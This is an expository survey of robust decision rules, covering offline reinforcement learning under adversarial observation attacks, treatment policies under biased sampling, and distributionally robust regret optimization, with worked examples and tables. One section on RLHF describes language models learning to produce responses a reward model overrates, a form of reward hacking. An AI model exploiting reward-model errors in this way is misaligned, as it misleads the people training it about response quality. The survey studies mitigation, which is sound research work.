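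RORL therefore combines smoothing with pessimism. For each logged state, it searches a small neighbourhood for the state $\hat s$ whose Q-value differs most from that of the logged state, and penalizes the squared difference. The penalty weights increases in value more heavily than decreases, because overestimation is the greater danger offline. With weights of 0.8 on increases and 0.2 on decreases, an increase of 2 adds 3.2 to the penalty and a decrease of 2 adds 0.8.

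Next, RORL lowers the Q-values of the policy's own actions in these altered states. It trains ten Q-functions and subtracts their standard deviation, which is large where the log has little data. Finally, it penalizes the largest change in the policy's action probabilities within the neighbourhood. When Yang and colleagues removed one component at a time, performance under attack fell most without the lowering of Q-values and least without their smoothing.

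The last penalty connects RORL to $V-U$. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the largest change in a policy's actions gives an upper bound on the loss from an attack. Penalizing that change is a cautious substitute for penalizing the loss, because a different action may do no harm. The penalty can also discourage correct behaviour, since a car ought to act differently at 15 and 20 metres and RORL penalizes the difference. Their own theorem bounds the policy's shortfall when nobody attacks, in a class of problems with linear structure, so the evidence for robustness is experimental.

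A successor, *Towards Robust Policy* (2024), also alters observations during offline training, with separate attacks on the policy and on the network that estimates its value.

Another approach keeps the policy unchanged and tries to recover the true state. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) trains a diffusion model, a type of model often used to generate images by removing noise in stages, on logged sequences. At deployment, the model receives the altered observation, the previous action and its own estimates of the earlier states. It denoises the observation 50 times in parallel and passes the average to the policy. Because an error in one estimate can make the next less accurate, the model also trains on its own earlier estimates in place of the true states.

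This provides some of what C-ACoE lacks offline, because the diffusion model learns from the log which states can plausibly follow one another. But the model returns a single estimate, and a skilled attacker might choose alterations that look like plausible transitions. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) adds that a user must set the number of denoising steps by hand to suit the type and scale of the noise.

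Yang and Xu say that agents can't be adversarially trained offline. This is accurate only for attacks that span a whole episode, because RORL searches for damaging observations near the logged states during offline training. Research on offline training and on training with a simulator remains separate. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), which trains with a simulator, does not compare its method experimentally with offline ones because the settings and assumptions differ.

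Venkatesh and colleagues' results suggest a simpler method: learn an ordinary Q-function from a log and apply the worst-case rule only when choosing actions at deployment. In two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from applying the rule when choosing actions, and training the Q-function with it added little or nothing. However, these tests used simulators, and the Q-function would have to be accurate in every state that the attacker could disguise, so the result may not carry over to logged data.

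### Estimating the loss directly

For a known attacker, an analyst can estimate $V-U$ from a log without either surrogate. A policy that sees $\mu(s)$ when the true state is $s$ acts like one that sees $s$ and takes the action $\pi(\mu(s))$. Under the swap, "B for mild, A for severe" becomes "A for mild, B for severe". $V$ and $U$ are therefore the values of two ordinary policies, and importance weighting can estimate both if the log records the true states. With enough records from the hospital with the resistant infection, the estimates would approach 0.60 and 0.45.

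Measuring this loss requires coverage, meaning that the log must contain the mistakes the attacker would cause, such as giving B to severe patients. Competent doctors may have avoided those mistakes. For attacks on actions, *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) argues that a log of unaltered actions cannot show whether a policy still works under attack, and turns to further training in a simulator. That conclusion is too strong for attacks on observations when the behaviour policy sometimes took the mistaken actions without being attacked.

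If the attacker is unknown, the analyst has to find the attacker's most damaging rule for choosing observations. Venkatesh and colleagues note that once the policy is fixed, this problem is itself a Markov decision process, in which the attacker sees the true state, chooses an observation and earns the negative of the policy's reward. An offline algorithm could in principle solve it from the same log, but its pessimism would have to be reversed. Assuming that untested options earn the attacker little would make the policy look safer than it is, so the analyst should assume that each does as much damage as the log allows.

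## Do the criteria choose different policies?

In the four-policy example, worst-case value, regret and gain each picked a different winner, but it is easy to construct an example where they do. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (Lei, Sahoo and Wager, 2023) answers the question exactly for a common practical problem, which is deciding whom to treat when trial participants may not represent the people who will get the treatment. Antidepressant trials, for example, rely on volunteers, who may respond differently from people who don't volunteer.

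### When volunteers differ from everyone else

The trial assigns treatment at random, so its comparison between treated and untreated volunteers is sound. The doubt is about who volunteered. Lei and colleagues let the chance of joining depend in any way on recorded characteristics $x$, because a hospital can observe those in its own patients. They limit only the influence of what nobody recorded. Among people with the same $x$, the chance of joining for those with any particular pair of potential outcomes must be within a factor $\Gamma$ of the average chance:

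$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{P(\text{joins}\mid x,\,Y(0),\,Y(1))}{P(\text{joins}\mid x)}\le\Gamma .$$

In Kallus and Zhou's method, $\Gamma$ limited hidden influences on who got the treatment. Here it limits hidden influences on who took part.

It follows that any outcome can be at most $\Gamma$ times as common among the hospital's patients as in the trial, and at least $1/\Gamma$ times as common. The lowest possible mean comes from multiplying the frequency of the worst outcomes by $\Gamma$ and that of the rest by $1/\Gamma$. Probabilities must still add up to one, so the "worst outcomes" are the lowest $1/(\Gamma+1)$ of them. If $C(Y)$ is the average of the others, the lowest possible mean is

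$$\Gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Y]-(\Gamma-1)\,C(Y).$$

Suppose treated volunteers have outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 8, every untreated volunteer has an outcome of 3, and $\Gamma=3$. The lowest quarter of treated outcomes averages 1 and the rest average 5. In the worst case, the lowest quarter grows to three quarters of the population, and the mean falls from 4 to 2. In the best case, the mean rises to 6. The treatment's average effect was 1 in the trial, but among the hospital's patients it could be anywhere from −1 to 3.

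### Where each rule draws the line

Let $L_1$ and $U_1$ be the lowest and highest possible mean outcomes with treatment, and $L_0$ and $U_0$ the lowest and highest without treatment. Lei and colleagues show that each rule treats people with characteristics $x$ when the average effect in the trial, $\tau(x)$, reaches a threshold.

| Rule | Treats when | Threshold for $\tau$ | Threshold in the example | Decision when $\tau=1$ |
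|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (trust the trial) | Trial mean is higher with treatment | 0 | 0 | Treat |
| Maximin | $L_1\ge L_0$ | $H$ | 1.33 | Withhold |
| Gain over treating no one | $L_1\ge U_0$ | $H^+$ | 1.33 | Withhold |
| Gain over treating everyone | $U_1\ge L_0$ | $H^-$ | 0 | Treat |
| Minimax regret | $L_1+U_1\ge L_0+U_0$ | $(H^++H^-)/2$ | 0.67 | Treat |

The maximin rule compares the two lowest means. Substituting the formula for the lowest mean and rearranging gives

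$$H=\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\big[C(Y(1))-C(Y(0))\big].$$

When the baseline is to treat no one, the gain rule assigns treatment only if it helps in every possible world, so the rule compares the worst mean with treatment to the best mean without it. Both means can occur in the same world because a trial never shows both outcomes for one person, and the patients who would do worst with treatment may be the ones who would do best without it. When the baseline is to treat everyone, the rule withholds treatment only if withholding it helps in every possible world.

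The regret rule compares the largest possible loss from treating, $U_0-L_1$, with the largest possible loss from withholding treatment, $U_1-L_0$. It treats when the first is no larger than the second, which puts its threshold halfway between $H^+$ and $H^-$. In the example, the two losses are 1 and 3, so the rule treats.

The thresholds satisfy $H^-\le H\le H^+$ because the best mean outcome without treatment is harder to beat than the worst. All the robust rules treat when $\tau$ is above $H^+$ and withhold treatment when it is below $H^-$. Between those values, the gain rule keeps the baseline, whether that is to treat or to withhold. $H$ can be negative, so the maximin rule sometimes treats people who would be excluded based on the trial's averages.

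The ordering also means that worst-case gain can't determine which of the other two criteria to use. $H$ and the midpoint both lie between $H^-$ and $H^+$, so under the gain rule a hospital that already follows either the maximin policy or the regret policy would keep its current policy.

### Treating three quarters of the patients

Lei and colleagues consider only policies that make the same decision for everyone with the same characteristics. A hospital could instead treat a randomly chosen share of them.

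| Share treated | Value if the treated mean is 2 | Value if it is 6 | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three quarters | 2.25 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| All | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

With a share $s$ treated, the regret is $s$ in the bad world and $3(1-s)$ in the good one. The two are equal at $s=3/4$. Cui and Han (2025), in *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, give the general formula for an effect between $L<0$ and $U>0$:

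$$s=\frac{U}{U-L},\qquad \text{worst-case regret}=\frac{-L\,U}{U-L}.$$

The derivation is for quantiles of individual effects, but the algebra is the same for averages. Without randomizing, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is the smaller of $-L$ and $U$, and randomizing can at most halve it. Randomizing doesn't improve the maximin value here, because the worst-case value of a mixed policy is a weighted average of 2 and 3, which is highest when nobody gets the treatment.

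One objection is that a lottery gives patients with identical records different care. The guarantee also applies only to the average. In the good world, untreated patients still miss a gain of 3 on average.

It also matters whether the hospital draws the lottery once or separately for each patient. If it draws separately for many patients, the average shortfall will be close to 0.75 at worst. If it draws once for everybody, the expected shortfall is the same, but in the good world there is a one in four chance of losing the full 3. A government deciding whether to pass a law can only draw once. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem in its treatment example by defining the action as the fraction of the population to treat.

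Randomizing is easiest to defend when a programme has too few places or starts in stages, since some people must go without anyway. In other cases a hospital can reasonably refuse to randomize, which in this example raises its worst-case regret by only 0.25. Under the deterministic rule, however, a tiny change in the estimated bounds can switch everyone's treatment at once, whereas the randomized share changes gradually.

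### When the criterion makes no difference

The lowest possible mean is the midpoint of the range minus half its width. Maximin and minimax regret can therefore disagree only when one option's range is wider than the other's. In the example, the widths are 4 and 0, so maximin chooses the treatment only if its midpoint is at least 2 higher, but it is only 1 higher.

Under biased sampling, the width depends on how spread out the outcomes were in the trial. If treatment shifts the whole distribution of outcomes without changing its shape, the widths are equal, and both rules make the same choice as the ordinary one. The regret rule also matches the ordinary rule whenever both distributions are symmetric, as in the example. For yes-or-no outcomes such as recovery, only the gain rule can differ from the ordinary rule. Maximin and regret agree with it at every $\Gamma$, because a higher rate in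 the trial raises both the lowest and the highest possible rate.

The ordinary policy can be robust under another ambiguity set without any condition on the shape of the outcomes. *Externally Valid Policy Choice* (Adjaho and Christensen, 2022) allows every population within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the trial population, with characteristics held fixed and no upper or lower limit on outcomes. The most damaging change lowers each person's outcome under the chosen policy by $\varepsilon$. Every policy loses the same amount, so the ordinary policy also has the highest worst-case value. It also has the largest worst-case gain over treating no one, unless its gain in the trial was below $\varepsilon$, in which case treating no one is better. The ordinary policy minimizes worst-case regret too, because an adversary can widen the gap between any two different policies by the same amount,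 $\varepsilon$.

This result fails when characteristics can shift too, because an adversary can move people who benefit from treatment just outside the group that the policy treats. Adjaho and Christensen show this with a trial of business training for 2,009 Kenyan firms run by women. Training raised profits by about 157 shillings on average. Among simple policies based on earlier profits, the best in the trial was to train the 98% of firms that had earned between 40 and 3,034 shillings. But training every firm had a much higher worst-case value even at $\varepsilon=1$, which lets the average effect in the new population differ from 157 by at most 1 shilling. Adjaho and Christensen consider $\varepsilon=50$ reasonable for a four-year delay. The calculation requires a guess about each firm's individual effect, but training every firm also had the higher worst-case value from $\varepsilon=0.5$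 under the opposite guess about how a firm's two potential outcomes are related.

### The same rules with a hidden confounder

Jin and colleagues find the same structure when the uncertainty comes from hidden confounding in logged data. Their maximin policy compares the lowest possible mean outcome under treatment with the lowest possible mean without treatment. Their gain policy compares the lowest possible mean under treatment with the highest possible mean without it. They contrast both policies with an earlier rule by Pu and Zhang, which assigns treatment when the midpoint of the range of possible effects is positive.

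In the hospital with drugs A and B and $\Gamma=2.5$, the gain rule keeps A if A is already in use, while the regret rule switches to B. If it could randomize, the regret rule would give B to 72% of patients, because switching could lose up to 12 recoveries per 100 patients or gain up to 31. The maximin rule would also switch, because B's lowest possible recovery rate is higher for both mild patients (0.78 against 0.74) and severe patients (0.44 against 0.16). In the trial example, however, the maximin rule agrees with the gain rule instead of the regret rule.

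The ranges now depend on how often each drug appears in the log. Few severe patients received A, so the range of possible recovery rates for them under A is very wide. The rules can therefore disagree here when the outcome is yes-or-no, although they can't under biased sampling.

Jin and colleagues also studied Head Start, an American preschool programme. The ordinary policy enrolled no children, while a robust policy gave priority to those with poorer and less educated parents. Maximizing the worst-case gain over enrolling no one could not have produced the robust policy, because if no policy improves on zero enrolment when the analyst trusts the data, none can do so in the worst case.

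### Two experiments

Lei and colleagues first tested the rules on simulated data with one characteristic, $x$, spread evenly between −3 and 3. Treatment raises the outcome by 1.5, but for a hidden 20% of people the benefit falls by $5x$ when $x$ is positive. The researchers trained each policy on 20,000 records, changed the hidden share in the test population, and repeated this six times. The table shows average outcomes with $\Gamma=2$. The last row comes from the formula for the regret rule and leaves out the small random noise.

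| Policy | Hidden share 10% | 20% (as in training) | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Maximin | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gain over treating no one | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gain over treating everyone | 1.12 | 0.76 | −0.36 | −1.86 |
| Minimax regret | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The choice of baseline matters far more here than the choice between maximin and gain. With $\Gamma=2$, the hidden share can range only from 10% to 40%, so the last two columns fall outside the ambiguity set. The cautious policies therefore have their largest advantages under shifts they were not designed for.

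Lei and colleagues say that, to their surprise, the regret rule treats more people than the ordinary rule in this simulation, but their formula implies that it treats fewer. For a positive $x$, the average effect can be anywhere from $1.5-2x$ to $1.5-0.5x$. The regret rule treats when the midpoint of this range is positive, which holds up to $x=1.2$, while the ordinary rule treats up to $x=1.5$. With $\Gamma=4$, the regret rule's cut-off falls to about 0.7.

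The second experiment used a field trial from Michigan's 2006 primary election, in which some voters received a letter listing their own and their neighbours' voting records. Lei and colleagues hid whether each person had voted in the 2004 primary. They split the data so that 67% of the study population had voted in that primary, compared with 18% of the 126,036 people in the target population.

| Policy | Share sent the letter | Turnout |
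|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 31.1% |
| Maximin, $\Gamma=1.1$ | 87% | 32.7% |
| Maximin, $\Gamma\ge1.2$ | 100% | 33.8% |
| Gain over sending to everyone, $\Gamma\ge1.1$ | 100% | 33.8% |
| Gain over sending to no one, $\Gamma=1.1$ | 44% | 29.3% |
| Gain over sending to no one, $\Gamma=1.2$ | 25% | 27.8% |
| Gain over sending to no one, $\Gamma=1.5$ | 0% | 26.5% |

The result for the gain over sending to no one matches the theory's prediction. With $\Gamma=1.5$, a group in which 20% vote without the letter would need 45% turnout with it to pass the test. The maximin result is harder to explain, because voting is a yes-or-no outcome and the exact maximin policy should therefore match the ordinary one. The rise from 66% to 100% probably reflects how the algorithm learned from these data, and is weak evidence about the criterion. Lei and colleagues warn that their theory assumes continuous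 outcomes.

### Learning the regret rule

Neither experiment learned a regret policy from data. To learn a policy directly, without first estimating the thresholds, Lei and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with a score $z$ between 0 and 1 and treat when the score is at least one half. If $z$ is the share treated, the worst-case value is the lowest of many straight lines in $z$, one for each world. Maximizing such a function is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck at a false peak. The same is true of worst-case gain. (The problem is convex in $z$, though not in the weights of the neural networks that produce it.)

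For regret, Lei and colleagues prove that the best yes-or-no policy maximizes the worst case of $(2z-1)(Y(1)-Y(0))$. This criterion fails once $z$ can take values between 0 and 1. In the example with effects from −1 to 3, treating has a worst case of −1 and withholding has a worst case of −3, but $z=1/2$ scores 0 in every world, so it is chosen even though it favors neither action. They therefore add the term $\log|2z-1|$, which falls to minus infinity at $z=1/2$. This forces the policy to favor one action, but it splits the objective into two separate parts, one on each side of $z=1/2$, so the problem is no longer convex. They leave an algorithm for solving it to future work.

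Cui and Han first estimate the bounds $L$ and $U$ for each person. When the bounds have opposite signs, they label the person "treat" if $L+U$ is positive and "withhold" otherwise, and weight that person by $|L+U|$. An ordinary classifier with a convex loss can then learn the policy, even if the policy must be simple. However, errors in the estimated bounds carry over into the policy.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues instead accept an approximate answer. They call a rule *$\epsilon$-minimax* if its worst-case loss, which can be regret, is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible. Their algorithm, Hedge, uses a repeated game like Agarwal and Zhang's but updates weights on $I$ candidate rules instead of on the worlds. Each round, it finds the worst world for the current mix of rules, then shifts probability away from the rules with the highest losses in that world. If no loss exceeds $M$,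 averaging the mixes over $2M^2\ln(I)/\epsilon^2$ rounds gives an $\epsilon$-minimax rule.

In one test, a trial estimated an effect with a standard error of 1, and the effect in the target population could differ from the trial's true effect by up to 3. The candidates were 501 rules that treat everyone if the estimate exceeds some cut-off. With $\epsilon=0.15$, the algorithm took 9,974 rounds and about four minutes. The resulting mix of rules had a worst-case regret of 1.5002, compared with the lowest possible value of 1.5 and 1.744 for treating everyone whenever the estimate is positive.

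In this test, the share treated under an exact solution rises steadily from zero at an estimate of about −3 to 100% at about 3, and it is 67% at an estimate of 1. Cui and Han's formula gives the same 67% for an effect between −2 and 4, so sampling error hardly changes the answer here.

The cut-off at zero is also the best response to the adversary's nearly optimal strategy. A common shortcut is to compute that strategy and use the best response to it, but in this test the resulting policy does not meet the tolerance of 0.15.

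Hedge requires finding the worst world for any mix of rules, which in this test meant solving a few small problems in each round. For the losses with kinks that Fiechtner and Blanchet studied, finding the worst world is NP-hard even for a single decision, and approximating the minimax rule does not make it easier.

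## Is guarding the worst-case value too cautious?

Savage complained that the maximin rule is too cautious. A fair test of this complaint has to give DRO and DRRO the same ambiguity set, since any rule looks cautious if its set is larger. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) make this comparison for language models in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

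Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns from these comparisons to score the preferred response higher. The language model then trains to produce high-scoring responses. But the scores only estimate what people want, and over long training the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. In a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the reward model's scores kept rising during training, while scores from a stronger reward model rose and then fell.

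In the terms used so far, the prompt is the context, a complete response is the action, and the language model is the policy. The log of comparisons is fixed, but the language model generates new responses throughout training, and the reward model scores them. The learner can try any response but gets no new evidence about whether people like it.

### One small problem for each prompt

Wang and colleagues define a Wasserstein set around the estimated rewards. Only average rewards affect a policy's value, so the set reduces to requiring that, for each prompt, the absolute errors in the responses' average rewards add up to at most a budget $\delta$.

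If the policy can choose its response probabilities separately for each prompt, the problem splits into one problem per prompt, because nothing the policy or the adversary does for one prompt limits what it can do for another. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the split is only approximate in that case.

Let $\hat r_i$ be the estimated reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability that the policy gives it. The worst-case regret for a prompt is

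$$\max_i\big\{\hat r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\big\}-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j .$$

For any true rewards, some single response is best, so we only need to compare the policy with each response $i$ in turn. The adversary increases regret the most by raising the reward of response $i$ by the full $\delta$. Always giving that response then earns $\delta$ more, while the policy, which gives it with probability $\pi_i$, earns only $\delta\pi_i$ more. The calculation is easy because value is linear in the policy's probabilities, unlike the losses with kinks that Fiechtner and Blanchet studied.

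The policy that minimizes this regret has a form called *water-filling*. If response 1 has the highest estimate, every other response gets the probability

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max(\hat r_i-t,\,0)}{\delta},$$

and response 1 gets the rest. The level $t$ is the lowest number that meets two conditions. The amounts by which estimates exceed $t$ must add up to at most $\delta$, and so must the gaps between the top estimate and every estimate above $t$. A larger budget lowers the level, so more responses receive some probability.

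DRO instead maximizes

$$\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j-\delta\max_i\pi_i,$$

because the adversary does the most damage to a policy's value by lowering the reward of its most probable response. The penalty is the same whether that response has the highest estimate or the lowest. The solution gives equal probabilities to some number of the top responses.

### An example with three responses

Suppose the estimated rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.5. For DRRO, the level $t$ satisfies $(1-t)+(0.8-t)=0.5$, so $t=0.65$. The second response gets probability $0.15/0.5=0.3$ and the first gets 0.7. For DRO, the worst-case value is 0.50 with only the top response, 0.65 with an equal split between the top two, and 0.50 with an equal split among all three, so the DRO policy is the two-way split.

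| True rewards | Always the top response | DRRO (0.7, 0.3, 0) | DRO (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| First response worth only 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Second response worth 1.3 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| First response worth 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| **Worst-case value** | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| **Worst-case regret** | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

DRO has its largest regret when the first response is better than estimated. That case doesn't affect the maximin choice, because every policy does well in it. Compared with DRRO, DRO raises the worst-case value by 0.06, but its value is 0.04 lower if the estimates are right and 0.14 lower if the first response is worth 1.5.

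The two rules also differ in how they change as the budget grows. Up to a budget of 0.2, both always give the top response. Above 0.2, DRO jumps to an equal split between two responses, and above 1.4 to an equal split among all three, as if there were no estimates. DRRO changes its probabilities gradually, and with a budget of 2 it still chooses 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all responses correctly, DRRO's true value is at least as high as DRO's, whatever the budget. This supports the charge that DRO is too cautious, but it is a weak argument for DRRO, because always giving the top-ranked response is better than either when the ranking is correct. In the example, DRRO's value lies between the other two in every world, so it is never the best of the three. Its advantage is that it is never more than 0.21 behind the best response.

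### Which rule needs better data

A second argument concerns coverage. Wang and colleagues consider errors in the reward model that can be larger for responses the data rarely show. If $\mu(y)$ is the share of the data that covers response $y$, $\pi^\star$ is the best policy and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the weighted error, then DRO's regret for one prompt is at most

$$2\varepsilon\,\max_y\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

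DRRO's bound replaces $\pi^\star(y)$ with the largest difference between $\pi^\star(y)$ and the probability that a plausible rival policy assigns to $y$. A rival policy is plausible if it would be best for some rewards in the set.

DRRO's bound is lower when all the plausible policies rely on the same rare response. Suppose that response makes up 1% of the data, the best policy gives it half the time, and its rivals give it with probabilities within 0.1 of that. The ratio is then 50 for DRO and 10 for DRRO, if the data cover the other responses well. But if the best policy always gives a response that makes up half of the data, and a plausible rival always gives one that makes up 1%, the ratio is 2 for DRO and 100 for DRRO. DRO's guarantee requires good coverage only of the best policy, as in pessimistic offline learning, while DRRO's also requires good coverage of its rivals. The first case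 is more likely here because the comparison is limited to policies close to the initial model.

### From the formula to a training bonus

A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues build DRRO into an existing training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

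The exact formula would add a bonus of $\delta$ to the reward of the response with the highest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, meaning one that scores well but that the model seldom gives. DRRO only adds to scores, whereas a pessimistic learner would lower the score of an uncertain response. The "hard" version gives the whole bonus to one response in the group. The "soft" version spreads it over all of them, with weights based on $\exp\{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau\}$, and a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the spread more even. The budget can also grow as the model moves away from its starting point, since the reward model is probably less reliable there.

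The soft version is only loosely connected to the theory. Spreading the bonus provably adds an error of at most $\tau\log n$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of up to 128 tokens, this bound is about 2,900 at the temperature used in the experiment, where rewards changed by only a few points.

The bonus can also nearly disappear, because the algorithm divides by the probabilities of the sampled responses to estimate the weights. If 16 responses have equal rewards and probabilities and the budget is 40, the bonuses add up to 40, but they add up to about 0.0002 if one response is a million times less probable than the others. Responses of 128 tokens can easily differ in probability by that much, so it is unclear how much of the measured improvement comes from the bonus.

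### The language-model experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The prompts came from a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Training used a proxy reward model with 184 million parameters, and a larger reward model served as the judge of true quality. To make the proxy reasonably accurate, the researchers first fine-tuned it on 20,000 pairs of responses labelled by the judge. It then agreed with the judge on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs.

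Each run made 300 updates, with 16 responses to each of 16 prompts per update. No method used the usual penalty for moving away from the initial model. The table shows the highest average judge score on 512 held-out prompts, as an improvement over the initial model, and the proxy's score at the same point. All figures are averages over five random seeds.

| Method | Peak score from the judge | Proxy's score at that point |
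|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| DRRO, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Five reward models, average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| BSPO, which discourages responses unlike the training data | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| Five reward models, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| InfoRM, which adds a penalty from a second model | 0.87 | 2.90 |
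| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

DRO came last with a score of 0.79, well behind methods that made no allowance for errors in the reward model. With a budget of zero, DRO is the same as GRPO, so with a well-chosen budget it should score at least about 1.27. The low score shows that the budget was too large for DRO, so it is weaker evidence than it first seems that guarding the worst-case value is too cautious.

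The tuning also favoured DRRO. Wang and colleagues searched 20 combinations of settings for the soft version with a growing budget and chose among them by the judge's scores, while DRO had a fixed budget. The hard version of DRRO, which follows the exact formula most closely, did worse than both GRPO and PPO. Replacing value with regret was therefore not enough to beat ordinary training, and the winning result also depended on the soft bonus and the growing budget.

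A learned judge is useful because it can score every response, so the researchers know exactly what the policy should maximize. The experiment can therefore show whether a method does well on a known objective when it is given only an imperfect proxy for it, but not whether people would prefer the responses. The judge makes errors too, and the proxy probably shares some of them, since it learned from the judge's labels and both build on the same family of models. A policy that exploits a shared error would get high scores from both.

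DRRO's advantage also depended on the quality of the proxy. The methods had similar results with a larger proxy that agreed with the judge on 95.2% of pairs. They differed more with the original small proxy, whose agreement was 73.6% before fine-tuning.

### When DRO guards against the wrong thing

The comparison is cleaner in Nietert and Kuhn's regression problems, because the true regret is known. They proved that DRO's regret can be much higher than the lowest possible, but in the limit of small shifts, DRO, MRO and even ordinary least squares all come within a constant factor of that minimum.

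For larger shifts, DRO still achieves the best rate if the noise is concentrated in a few directions. Nietert and Kuhn measure this concentration with the *effective rank*, which is the total variance of the noise divided by its largest variance in any one direction. The effective rank is 1 if all the noise affects one output, and 199 if 199 outputs have independent noise of equal variance.

One of their test problems has 200 inputs and 200 outputs. Each output equals the matching input, so the correct coefficients are all 1. Every output except the first also has noise with a variance of 1. An adversary shrinks the first input in the training data to about 27% of its true size, within a Wasserstein radius of 1. With unlimited data, their formulas give these results:

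| Method | Coefficient on the first input | Coefficient on each other input | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 3.76 | 1.00 | 7.6 |
| DRO | 3.76 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| Least squares with a penalty on the coefficient matrix | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.003 |

The noise adds 199 to the loss of every predictor. It cancels out of the regret, but it lets the adversary in DRO do more damage by enlarging the errors on the noisy outputs than by exploiting the first coefficient. A coefficient of 3.76 therefore adds nothing to the worst-case loss, and DRO leaves it alone while shrinking the 199 coefficients that were already right. Its caution is misdirected more than excessive. Noise also misdirects DRO in Agarwal and Zhang's example of the quiet and noisy worlds, but here DRO does worse than a method with no protection at all.

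In simulations with finite samples, DRO's regret rose with the number of inputs and outputs, while the regret of MRO and the penalized method stayed roughly constant. But MRO does not protect against a badly chosen radius. When Nietert and Kuhn gave the methods radii far larger than the true shift, ordinary least squares had the lowest regret.

They also used records of internet traffic from 268 Czech institutions to predict the number of bytes sent from the number of packets, after halving one of the packet counts. MRO and the penalized method again did better than DRO as the number of outputs grew, but by less than in the simulations. Nietert and Kuhn warn that such gaps may not appear in every problem.

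### Ambulances and taxis

Planners who place vehicles before a storm face a similar problem, because much of a storm's cost is the same whatever they decide. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (Sanabria, 2026) shows how such a cost can distort DRO's choice. In its example, plan A costs 2 in one state and 1 in another, while plan B costs 1 and 101. DRO chooses A. If the first state also brings an unavoidable cost of 1,000 under both plans, that state becomes the worst case for both, and DRO switches to B to save 1. The switch raises its worst-case regret from 1 to 100, whereas DRRO chooses A with or without the added cost.

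Other rules can depart further from the ordinary plan than DRO does. In another of Sanabria's examples, a city has six ambulances to divide between two sides of a river. The forecast gives an 80% chance of clear weather, 5% of an eastern storm and 15% of a western storm, and the adversary may move 20 percentage points of probability. Moving a third ambulance to the east would cut driving by 370 minutes in an eastern storm and add 240 minutes in a western one.

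| Ambulances, east and west | Expected cost under the forecast | Worst-case expected cost | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 419.7 | 567.3 | 92.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 437.2 | 611.6 | 84.0 |

Both DRO and a planner who trusts the forecast choose two and four, while DRRO chooses three and three. DRRO's choice adds an expected 17.5 minutes under the forecast but reduces worst-case regret by 8.5 minutes.

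Sanabria also proves that if the list of plans is finite and the ordinary plan is the single best one for the past data, it has zero worst-case regret up to some radius. In the ambulance example, this holds until the adversary can move about 2.9 percentage points of probability. Below that threshold, no plan does better than the ordinary one in any world in the set, so choosing a more protective plan can only make results worse.

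The main test used New York taxi data. Sanabria chose a fleet size using data from one period and calculated what it would have cost in a later one. This works because demand records, unlike logged decisions, can be used to calculate the cost of any fleet. The table shows fleet sizes in blocks of vehicles and how much more each robust fleet would have cost per test period than the ordinary fleet.

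| Training and test periods | Ordinary fleet | DRRO fleet | DRO fleet | Extra cost, DRRO | Extra cost, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17, 2017–18 | 2,653 | 2,800 | 2,900 | 3,713 | 6,766 |
| 2017–18, 2018–19 | 2,423 | 2,550 | 2,650 | 3,302 | 6,366 |
| 2022–23, 2023–24 | 1,026 | 1,050 | 1,100 | −227 | −345 |
| Year before Hurricane Sandy, year with Sandy | 4,418 | 4,700 | 4,900 | 3,546 | 8,610 |

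DRO gave the largest fleet in all four tests. In three of them, it lost about twice as much as DRRO or more, but the ordinary fleet did better than both. The level of demand that determines the best fleet had fallen in those three tests, so extra vehicles were a waste under either rule. In the Sandy test, DRO's extra vehicles cost 20,606 per period and avoided only 11,996 in shortages. In the fourth test, that level of demand rose and DRO had the lowest cost, although the differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

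Two tests with ambulance data from storms in New York were less informative. DRRO did not change the ordinary plan before the blizzard Jonas. Before Hurricane Ida, it moved two units from the Bronx to Brooklyn and Queens, which lowered costs by about 0.2%.

### When the charge holds

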